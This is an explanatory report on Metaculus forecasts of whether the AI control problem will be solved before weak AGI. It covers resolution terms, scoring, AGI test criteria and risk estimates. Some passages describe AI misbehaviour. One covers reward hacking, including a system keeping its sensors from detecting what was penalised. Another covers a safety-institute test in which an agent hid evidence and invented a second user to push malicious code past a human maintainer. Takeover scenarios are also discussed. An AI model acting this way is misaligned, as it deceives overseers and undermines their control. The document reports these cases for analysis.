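# Metaculus forecasts on whether AI alignment will be solved before AGI

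## What the question asks and how Metaculus produces its number

Metaculus is an online platform where people give probabilities or dates for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. Users state a probability directly, whereas traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares. Metaculus combines the users' answers into a single figure, the community prediction. Many of its questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the broad abilities of a person. Question 6509, called the control question from here on, is one of these. Its title is "Will the control problem be solved before the creation of 'weak' Artificial General Intelligence?"

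The latest community prediction found for the question is 1%, which Metaculus displayed on the page of a related question by Haifisch, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*, in about mid-September 2024, judging by the news links there. In April 2022 the figure was 10%, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an entry in the site's AI Progress Essay Contest. The question's full resolution criteria (the written conditions for settling it), author, opening date and number of forecasters were not found. The 2022 essay is the best dated account of the question's terms.

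### Control and alignment

The alignment problem is how to give an AI the goals and values its makers intend. The control problem is the broader one of how to build very capable AI that does not act against its makers' interests, whether by giving it suitable goals or by limiting what it can do. The essayist makes the same distinction and confirms that the control question covers both approaches.

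Setting goals is hard because a system that learns from rewards will find whatever satisfies the stated objective. The Metaculus essay describes a simulated evolution that rewarded high average speed and produced tall creatures that fell over. In another case, the system avoided a penalty by keeping its sensors from detecting what was penalised. Wording the objective better would not fully solve the problem, because a trained system can acquire goals other than the one its designers trained it on and can meet situations unlike any in its training.

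The other approach is to restrict the machine, for instance by only letting it answer questions. The essayist thought such limits might be enough for systems of fairly low intelligence but would probably not be safe in the long run.

The question asks about the control problem, which is broader than alignment, so its probability is only an upper bound on the probability that alignment will be solved. Solving alignment would also solve the control problem, but so would a reliable way of confining machines, even if alignment remained unsolved. A consistent forecaster who gives the control question 1% therefore cannot give more than 1% to alignment being solved by the same deadline and to the same standard.

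### The terms, and who applies them

In the essayist's paraphrase, the question resolves Yes only if the control problem is "considered solved" before the first AGI, but the paraphrase doesn't specify who decides this. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, only administrators can resolve a question, so by default the decision falls to the site's staff. For the questions it considers most important, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more people with authority to decide the outcome. The essay doesn't mention a council for this question.

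The deadline is weak AGI, a single system that passes the short list of tests in question 3479. The essayist explicitly states that a later solution resolves the question as No, even if it comes before superintelligence, meaning AI that does any task at least as well as the best humans. No therefore covers both a world where nobody ever solves the problem and one where researchers solve it a month after weak AGI but still before superintelligence. How much the second case matters depends on the length of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. In April 2022 the community's median for this gap was about six months. On a list of AGI questions from after mid-May 2026, Metaculus shows a median of 28.1 months.

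A smaller uncertainty is which date counts as the arrival of weak AGI. The title refers to its "creation", whereas question 3479 asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce it. These dates can differ by months. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015, but the public did not hear of it until 27 January 2016. The essayist judged the difference unimportant on a scale of years, which is fair unless alignment is solved between the two dates.

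If AGI never arrives but somebody solves the control problem, the question would seem to resolve Yes, because the title's condition looks satisfied. If neither happens, the outcome depends on a clause that the essay does not reproduce. Metaculus question writers sometimes include such a clause. For example, a separate question on whether the arrival of superintelligence turns out well resolves as ambiguous if no superintelligence exists before 2300.

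Metaculus has two ways to close a question without a Yes or No answer. Administrators choose "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the criteria do not determine an answer. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, after the control question had opened; before then, administrators used "Ambiguous" for both cases. The site's examples include a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", which failed because researchers use the word in different senses and the criteria did not specify one.

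Metaculus also requires a yes-or-no question to have a clear mechanism for reaching each answer. If either mechanism is missing, administrators should annul the question, even when an event occurs that would otherwise count. A question may lean towards No because the burden of proof for Yes is high, as long as both mechanisms exist. It is easy to see how the control question could resolve No, since weak AGI could arrive without an accepted solution. The mechanism for Yes depends on how the criteria define "solved".

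Neither kind of closure produces a score. Forecasters who care about points therefore have reason to report the chance of Yes assuming the question resolves Yes or No, and the 1% is best read as that conditional probability.

### From individual forecasts to the community prediction

On a yes-or-no question, a user enters a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, the limits stated in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, and can revise it until the question closes. To compute the community prediction, Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. It then takes the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side. Forecasts by bots do not count unless the display indicates otherwise.

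The community prediction can change when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from the FAQ, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. When Cedar joins with a forecast of 20%, it drops to 60%, the middle value. When Bailey then withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts.

Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically. By default, it removes a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms it. That period is a little under five months for a four-year question but four years for a forty-year question, so forecasts that users might no longer defend can stay in the figure for a long time, though with less weight as newer ones come in.

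Near the ends of the scale, the median forecast can differ noticeably from the mean. On Haifisch's question the median was 77.0% and the mean 70.1%, a gap that a minority of low forecasts would produce. The gap can be larger when the median is very low. For example, if sixty users gave the control question 1% and forty gave it 30%, all with equal weight, the median would be 1% and the mean 12.6%. A community prediction of 1% is therefore compatible with a large minority who think a solution in time is a real possibility. The lowest available forecast is 0.1%.

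### Scores and the long wait

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a user gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no question the main formula, in an earlier version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, comes to

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1),

where *p* is that probability. A forecast of 50% earns 0, and complete confidence in the right answer would earn 100. The rule is "proper": users get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

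A forecast of 10% on the control question scores +85 if the answer is No and −232 if it is Yes. A forecast of 1% scores +99 or −564. Moving from 10% to 1% therefore gains 14 points if the answer is No and loses 332 if it is Yes, which is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance of Yes below about 4%. Moving from 1% to the floor of 0.1% gains another 1.3 points or loses another 332, and is worthwhile only below about 0.4%. The scoring rule therefore gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate their pessimism, but it gives pessimists similar scores if the answer is No.

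The second main score, the Peer score, follows the same pattern. It is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithm of *p* and the average of that logarithm across all other forecasters. If everyone else forecasts 1%, a user who forecasts 5% loses about 4 points when the answer is No and gains 161 when it is Yes.

Metaculus averages these single-moment scores over the whole period from opening to scheduled close, counting any time left after an early resolution as zero. The zeros remove an incentive to forecast insincerely. In the site's worked example, Alex may be fired at a performance review this week or, with a small chance, at the end of the year. Without the zeros, opening with an insincere 99% has an expected score of +68, compared with +36 for an honest forecast. With the zeros, the honest forecast has the higher expected score, +56 compared with +48.

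The drawback of this protection is that forecasters earn few points on distant questions, so those who forecast for points have little reason to spend time on them. On a hypothetical forty-year question that resolves as No after ten years, a steady forecast of 1% earns about 25 points instead of 99. Keeping a forecast current earns even less. On a twenty-year question that runs its full course and resolves as No, a user who moves from 3% to 1% for the final year gains about 0.15 of a point. For comparison, the median Baseline score on resolved yes-or-no questions was +17 as of November 2023.

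Forecasters also get little feedback on this question. A weather forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can learn within a season whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. The control question will resolve only once, probably with the answer that forecasters at 10% and at 1% both expected. Metaculus cautions that scores on individual questions are not very informative. Forecasters now expect weak AGI sooner than they did in 2022, which shortens the expected wait for a result but doesn't provide more than one.

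Metaculus's general record is only a partial guide to how accurate this forecast is. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports that its community prediction had a Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, of 0.108. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. That is a good result, but skill on those questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event with no agreed test for whether it has happened.

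### Questions of the same kind

No version of the control question turned up with a different deadline, such as the arrival of general AI, the more demanding system in question 5121. The AGI list from after mid-May 2026 has none, but it shows the weak AGI question still open, so the deadline had not yet passed. The list also includes a question of the same form, "Will mind uploading happen before AGI?", about copying a human mind into a computer, which 92 forecasters put at 0.5%. Haifisch's question is also about which of two developments will come first. In September 2024, 149 forecasters put the chance that a superintelligence limited to answering questions will come before a general one at 77%.

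Other Metaculus questions ask about alignment but not whether it will be solved before AGI. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) asks about an announcement on superintelligence alignment, with a deadline of June 30, 2027. The community prediction was 1% in September 2025, with 215 forecasters, and was still 1% on the question's 2026 Metaculus page, with 218. The matching 1% is weak support for the figure on the control question, because an announcement is much easier to verify than a solution and OpenAI could make one without having solved the problem.

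On another Metaculus question, forecasters predict what share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider that year's techniques good enough. The median forecast was 40.6% in September 2025, from 35 forecasters, and had fallen to 19.8% by 2026, from 37. These figures are predicted shares of experts, not probabilities of success, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1%.

A question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, also uses the word "solved". It stood at 11% with 44 forecasters in November 2025. Its deadline is five years after AGI, while the control question requires a solution before AGI.

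## Which machine sets the deadline

The control question depends on which comes first, a research result or a machine. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), question 3479, sets the deadline. A user named Anthony opened it on 18 January 2020, so its four tests are slightly older than OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The harder question about general AI, number 5121, opened in August 2020.

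### The tests for weak AGI

Question 3479, as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints it, requires a single software system that meets four conditions. The question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four.

- It must "reliably" pass a Turing test comparable to the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. In such a test, judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which, so it measures how well the machine imitates a person under questioning.
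- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set, or on a comparable set where people score that well. Each item contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "the cup would not fit in the box because it was too big", a reader needs everyday knowledge to see that "it" is the cup.
- It must match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system sees only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. This tests school mathematics and the reading of diagrams.
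- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Rewards in the game are rare, so it tests whether a system can learn to explore without constant feedback.

The system must also be "unified", meaning integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress while playing the Atari game. The author included this requirement to exclude a set of specialised programs "cobbled together", not to test introspection. A chatbot that handed the game to a separate game-playing program would presumably fail.

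The question can be settled by a demonstration of such a system, or by a confident and credible statement from its developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judges accept it only later. A ruling in 2027 could therefore give weak AGI a date in 2026. This means the deadline may already have passed even though question 3479 is still open, and a solution to the control problem announced today could turn out to be too late.

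### The tests for general AI

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, mirrors Question 5121 under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised*. According to the Manifold version, at least some humans, though not necessarily typical ones, can complete each of the question's tests.

- The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.
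- Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent. This tests dexterity and the ability to follow a long plan, and again one demonstration is enough.
- It must average at least 90% across all the subjects in a question-and-answer set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which tests breadth of knowledge.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises. Only one answer per problem counts, so the system cannot produce many programs and have someone pick the best.

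Manifold's version also requires at least 75% in every subject of the Hendrycks set. The February 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the 90% average, so Metaculus appears to have relaxed the criteria while forecasting was under way. A system that averages 92% but scores 60% in one subject would pass only under the newer wording.

### What current models have passed

Both questions were still open on the latest list from Metaculus, stored on 26 October 2026, and a search found no report that either has resolved since.

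Current models can very probably do what two of the weak AGI tests require. Blockchain News, summarising March 2026 posts by the business professor Ethan Mollick, credits GPT-3 with the Winograd result and GPT-4 with the SAT result, leaving only the Atari game. The summary is careless about some details, such as giving the SAT result as about 75% accuracy when the criterion is a percentile. But newer models can almost certainly do the mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the very hard problems of FrontierMath Tier 4.

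The limit on training data is a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than nine SAT exams, so it could answer everything correctly and still not qualify. Metaculus may have since dropped this limit, as it did the subject minimum in question 5121.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the format of the 2018 final. Four judges took part in four rounds, and in each round a judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one person. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. The post rates this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. Even a perfect imitation could fail by chance. If all four judges could only guess, the program would have an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least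 two of them, and it is unclear whether that counts as passing "reliably".

The Loebner contest dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025. A more popular question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. It had closed and was awaiting a decision in December 2024, and its outcome was not found. Question 3479, on weak AGI, therefore needs a substitute for the contest, and its judges would have to decide whether the substitute was hard enough.

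A search also found no published run of Montezuma's Revenge by a general model within the 100-hour limit. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader cited this game and the "unified" clause as the reasons for betting on No. Related results suggest that a general model may now be capable of such a run. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, although that game does not require the timed jumps of Montezuma's Revenge. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, where a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning between requests.

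For general AI, the robot test is probably the main obstacle. AGI Society reports evaluations of Astra in areas including software engineering, science and computer use, but not robotics. Forecasts also support this. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years earlier than the median for general AI at the time. The comparison is rough because that question had only 175 forecasters, while the general AI question had about 1,800.

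### Famous proofs and an open question

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then formalised and verified the proof. Neither achievement counts towards weak AGI, because the criteria only give credit for the four tests. The "unified" clause also matters, because the internal model that found the proof is a separate, stronger system than Astra. AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

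Great ability can be a handicap in the Turing test. Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, noted that a program that knows the exact population of Norway does not seem very human. A model that proves theorems would have to hide that ability. The LessWrong author expected developers to fix this fairly easily with extra training or a suitable prompt, but they would still have to choose to do it.

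A developer's statement could replace the demonstration, but it has to concern the listed criteria. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. According to AGI Society, neither man named a definition or a test. If OpenAI stated that Astra could meet all four conditions of question 3479, the question might resolve without anyone publishing an Atari run.

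### How the forecast dates have moved

The table gives the median dates for both questions. The February 2025 value is from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the March 2026 value is from a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The news site The Decoder reported the early 2020 value.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
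| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between 20 June and 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

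The last row has no exact date, but the weak AGI question had 682 comments by then, compared with 617 on 20 June.

The median forecast date for weak AGI was 21 months away in July 2025 and 24 months away in June 2026. In the latest forecast, it is between 10 and 15 months away. The medians for weak AGI and general AI are now about three years apart, so a control question tied to general AI would give researchers much more time.

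The latest forecast date for weak AGI was very uncertain. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would arrive before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after 1 November 2029. Some may believe an existing model already qualifies, which the dating rule would allow.

### Do the tests capture AGI?

The main criticism comes from a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*. The commenter argues that the conditions for weak AGI, apart from the Turing test, are narrow tasks, and that a system could pass them without being generally capable or dangerous. A laboratory could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network, so it would satisfy the "unified" clause, but it might be no better at anything else. A company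 might build one for the publicity. The commenter makes the same complaint about the conditions for general AI, because assembling a model car and answering multiple-choice questions are also specific tasks.

The post's author replied that the tests are so varied that a single system able to pass all of them would have to be general, and that nobody had built the specially trained system. The critic is right about the wording, because the clause excludes separate subsystems but not a single system trained for the tests. But the Turing test makes this shortcut hard, because judges can ask about anything. The easiest way to pass is probably to start from one of the best general models, and those models are not harmless. Astra, for instance, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

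Others on the forum say that Metaculus users usually notice where a question's criteria depart from its intent. If so, the dates are forecasts of when AI will pass these particular tests, and the criticism applies mainly to people who quote them as forecasts of AGI. Past forecasts give some reason to doubt that users account for this difference. In May 2023 the community gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by July 2024, which the LessWrong author found hard to imagine given the Turing test. An undated article in The Decoder reported a median of January 2026. Both dates passed with the question still open, although AI had improved enormously. Forecasters may have predicted the technology fairly well but paid too little attention to the question's formal criteria.

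A market on the general AI question gives the critics some support. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026, apparently with only seven traders. It resolves Yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the system that settles question 5121 an AGI. One guide is whether the system has fundamental limitations that would prevent it from, for example, running a company or developing new medicines. Because there are so few traders and one person's judgement decides the outcome, the 76% shows little more than that a few people share the critics' suspicion. If they are right that the harder list of criteria is too weak, the easier list is open to the same objection.

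The critic would prefer to forecast the automation of AI research directly, because that ability could lead to much more powerful systems. The post's author objects that by the time a machine could pass such a test, it might be too late to act on the result. The weak AGI tests avoid this problem if they give an early signal, but that would make them a poor deadline for a safety question. If a specially trained system passed them in 2027 while dangerous AI was still years away, the control question would resolve No even though researchers still had time. The 1% forecast would then understate the chance of a solution before the danger arrives.

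A late deadline would have the opposite effect. If dangerous machines arrived before anyone arranged a suitable Turing test or completed the Atari run, the control question would stay open. A solution found after the danger began could still resolve it as Yes, unless the judges later decided that one of those machines had already met the criteria.

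## How the probability fell and what it implies

Searches turned up only two dated values for the control question: the 10% in the April 2022 Metaculus essay and the 1% on the page of Haifisch's question in September 2024. These values show how far the community prediction fell over those 29 months, but not when it fell. Forecasters may have cut it suddenly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or gradually, and they may have changed it again after September 2024.

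When the probability fell nine percentage points, from 10% to 1%, the odds of a solution in time fell by a factor of eleven, from 1:9 to 1:99.

### How much earlier AGI dates could explain

Forecasters could have lowered the probability without becoming more pessimistic about alignment research. Between April 2022 and September 2024, the median date for weak AGI moved from 2037 to April 2028, so the time left for research shrank from about 15 years to about three and a half. A simple model of a race between alignment research and AGI illustrates how much that matters, though it is not Metaculus's method.

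Suppose that a solution and weak AGI each have a constant hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call the rate for a solution *s* and the rate for weak AGI *a*, and suppose the two events are independent. In any short interval the chances of the two events are in the ratio *s* to *a*, so the chance that the solution comes first is

P(solved first) = *s* / (*s* + *a*).

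A median wait of *m* years gives *a* = ln 2 / *m*, because half the probability must fall within *m* years. The 15-year median wait of April 2022 gives *a* = 0.046 per year, and a 10% chance of a solution in time then implies *s* = 0.005 per year. The 3.5-year wait of autumn 2024 gives *a* = 0.198 per year. If *s* is unchanged, the chance of a solution in time drops to about 2.5%.

On these assumptions, earlier AGI dates account for seven and a half points of the nine-point fall. For the probability to reach 1%, *s* must also fall to about 0.002. Forecasters might have lowered it because research disappointed them or because they took a stricter view of what "solved" requires.

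The remaining gap between 2.5% and 1% is too small to support much of a conclusion. If the display rounded to the nearest whole number, 1% could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts *s* between 0.001 and 0.003. The starting point is uncertain too. While the essayist was writing, the median for weak AGI moved from 2043 to 2037. If forecasters on the control question had not yet reacted to that change, their 10% should be paired with a wait of 21 years, and the same calculation gives 1.8% for 2024. The two medians also came from partly different groups of users.

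A constant rate is doubtful. A value of 0.005 implies a median wait of about 135 years for a solution, and few forecasters can have had that in mind. More plausibly, research builds on earlier research, so a solution is very unlikely in the next few years and becomes more likely later. If *s* rises steadily from zero in April 2022, at a pace that gives 10% with the 15-year wait for AGI, the change in AGI dates alone lowers the probability to about 1%, even if no one has become more pessimistic about the research.

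Long tails in the AGI forecast, by contrast, raise the chance of a solution in time. When *s* is small, that chance is roughly *s* multiplied by the average wait for AGI, and a few very long waits can raise the average a lot. In late October 2025 the median for weak AGI was about 23 months away, but forecasters gave a 25% chance to a date after May 2031, more than five and a half years away. With the same median and a constant rate of arrival, that point would be less than four years away.

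The timing of a solution and the timing of AGI may also not be independent. A solution could bring AGI forward, because companies would be more willing to build systems they trusted. Fear of an unsolved problem could delay AGI and leave more time to solve it. As AI systems improve, they can also do some of the safety research, so *s* may rise just as weak AGI approaches.

### Why "unsolved" does not mean "catastrophe"

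In April 2022 the community gave a 41% chance that the arrival of superintelligence would not turn out well, which leaves 59% for a good outcome. The forecast for solving the control problem before AGI was 10% at the time. Even if a timely solution guaranteed a good outcome, it would account for only 10 of the 59 percentage points. The other 49 must come from the 90% of cases in which the problem is still unsolved when AGI arrives. A forecaster who held both views would therefore expect a good outcome in at least 54% of those cases.

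Later figures point the same way, although they differ enormously. Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* shows the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and a newer Metaculus list updates it. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) covers existential risk, which usually includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) uses scenarios named by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, including "Paperclipalypse", in which AI destroys humanity.

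| Date | Event | Community prediction | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Superintelligence does not turn out well | 41% | Not given |
| About February 2025 | Paperclipalypse is the outcome by 2050 | 18.1% | 220 |
| 2025 | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% | 140 |
| Late October 2025 | Existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 | 40% | 104 |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 1% | 168 |

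Part of the spread comes from harm short of extinction. If AI systems held all the power and eight billion people lived on under them, the extinction question would resolve No, but many forecasters would call that an existential catastrophe. Aaronson's list has a separate "AI-Dystopia" outcome, which stood at 22.9%. Most forecasters do not seem to expect mass death short of extinction, however. On the 2026 list, the median forecast for the human population five years after AGI is 8.79 billion, and the lower quartile is 8.4 billion, though only 41 people had answered.

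The probability also depends on the period the forecast covers. The essayist multiplied three community predictions from April 2022 to get 4%: 30% for a global catastrophe by 2100, 20% for AI as its cause, and 67% for such a catastrophe killing at least 95% of people. A forum post, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, quotes later values of 38%, 46% and 68%, which give 12%. The 12% is several times the 1% or 2% for extinction, but it covers the rest of the century and includes outcomes with some survivors.

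Scoring also gives people a reason to understate the probability of extinction. If humanity survives, a user who believes the chance is 20% earns a Baseline score of +68 for forecasting honestly, but almost +100 for entering the lowest permitted forecast. If humanity dies out, the honest forecast would score higher, but nobody would be left to receive the points. A user who cares about points would therefore enter the minimum whatever they believed. Nobody knows how many do this. The control question is less affected, because people will probably still be around when weak AGI arrives.

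Different questions also attract different people, and groups of forecasters can disagree by far more than these figures do. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants discussed their disagreements about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. When opinions differ this much, a modest change in who answers can move the median a long way.

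*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects all such numbers. It argues that extinction by AI is too unlike any past event to infer its odds from experience, and that no theory exists from which to derive them. The table gives some support to this argument, but a forecaster can accept this view and still think a good outcome is possible even if alignment is unsolved.

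### Getting by without a full solution

Partial alignment methods may be enough for a good outcome. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed likely to suffice. The article itself is less optimistic and describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

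In March 2026, traders in the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* gave 3% to the option that humanity delays AI and works desperately until "alignment gets solved first". Other options allow for alignment turning out to be easy, so 3% is not the probability that alignment comes first. The market does show that people can expect a good outcome without expecting such an effort to finish in time.

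In *Arguably the most important topic about which a prediction market has yet been run*, a discussion of that market, one commenter thought even the market's list gave too little room to worlds where nobody solves alignment and humanity is fine anyway. The commenter argued that hard problems are seldom solved on the first attempt, that people usually overestimate the technologies that excite them, and that AGI might matter about as much as the internet. Another participant replied that people sometimes avoid disasters, such as nuclear war, only because they take them seriously.

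The argument that AI has been overhyped before is now weaker. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. The case for partial methods doesn't depend on AI falling short of expectations, but recent failures weaken that case. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence and invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable. The agent was caught, but current training had plainly not removed that behaviour.

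### The 2022 argument and the longer gap

The remaining possibility is that alignment is solved after weak AGI but before superintelligence, which would still resolve the control question as No. The 2022 essayist saw little hope of this because the community expected no solution before AGI and a median gap of about six months from AGI to superintelligence. Anyone who put off alignment research until AGI existed would therefore have too little time. The essayist also thought that even one superintelligence with the wrong goals would very probably bring terrible results, whatever people did to contain it. The essayist concluded that without much faster research and more caution from developers, humanity might face extinction or another very bad outcome in less than two decades.

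The community gave a good outcome a 59% chance, so it did not fully share the premise about superintelligence. The premise about time has since changed. The forecasts come from a question by casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. The last column below gives only a rough date for superintelligence, found by adding the median gap to the median date for weak AGI.

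| Date of forecast | Median gap | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters | Implied superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | About 6 months | 7 weeks to 27 months | Not given | 2037 or 2038 |
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months | 283 | Spring 2031 |
| Late October 2025 | 32.6 months | Not given | 332 | Mid-2030 |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months | 357 | Early 2030 |

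The gap between weak AGI and superintelligence had grown sevenfold by the November 2024 forecast on casens's question and has shrunk by a third since. It is still far longer than in 2022, which somewhat weakens the essayist's objection to waiting for AGI. But forecasts now put weak AGI so much closer that the time researchers have before superintelligence, measured from the date of each forecast, has fallen from more than 15 years to about three and a half.

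In the race model, at a rate of 0.002 a year, a solution has less than a 1% chance of arriving before superintelligence when the median gap is 28 months. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about 0.3 a year, which is 150 times as high. With the six-month gap of 2022, it would have had to be almost 700 times as high. The longer gap therefore helps mainly if weak AGI makes safety research dramatically faster. What AI systems have done in mathematics makes that conceivable, but a mathematical proof is much easier to check than a claim that a powerful AI is safe.

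In January 2026, Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* restated the pessimistic argument with an earlier deadline. Colbourn put the chance of AGI in 2026 at 10%, expected AGI to automate AI research and lead quickly to superintelligence, and assumed that nobody would solve alignment that year. Because the whole world is at stake, Colbourn argued, governments should plan for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving rather than the median date. This is a reasonable rule for deciding when to take precautions, but a forecast of catastrophe still depends on a short gap between AGI and superintelligence and on the failure of every partial alignment method.

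### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano is much more worried about the near future. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he began by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people have no more power to stop them than one person has to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

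A takeover in this sense need not kill everyone, so the warning does not directly contradict the 1% for extinction. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that human self-determination would end even if they survived. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports the further claim that most people in the audience were more likely to die from an AI accident than from anything else. That claim is hard to reconcile with Metaculus's median forecast of 8.79 billion people alive five years after AGI.

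On a podcast a few days later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. The interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), also records an estimate of perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Metaculus users expect slower progress. They gave only a 25% chance that superintelligence would arrive even within eight and a half months of weak AGI.

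The disagreement is mostly about speed and what follows from it, because Christiano also expects AGI to arrive before a solution. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the answer while rapidly improving one another. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) thought full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. At the short end of that range, the gap would be closer to the six months forecast in 2022 than to the 28 months forecast in 2026.

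Metaculus users had less evidence when they made their forecasts. They gave the 1% forecast on the control question more than two years before the lectures, and the most recent gap forecast no later than 26 October 2026, before Christiano spoke.

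## Whether "solved" can be judged

The control question can resolve Yes only if someone can tell that researchers have solved the control problem. Metaculus wants readers to be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies a question's terms. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it suggests asking about the country's score in a published freedom index instead. No comparable index exists for control of AI.

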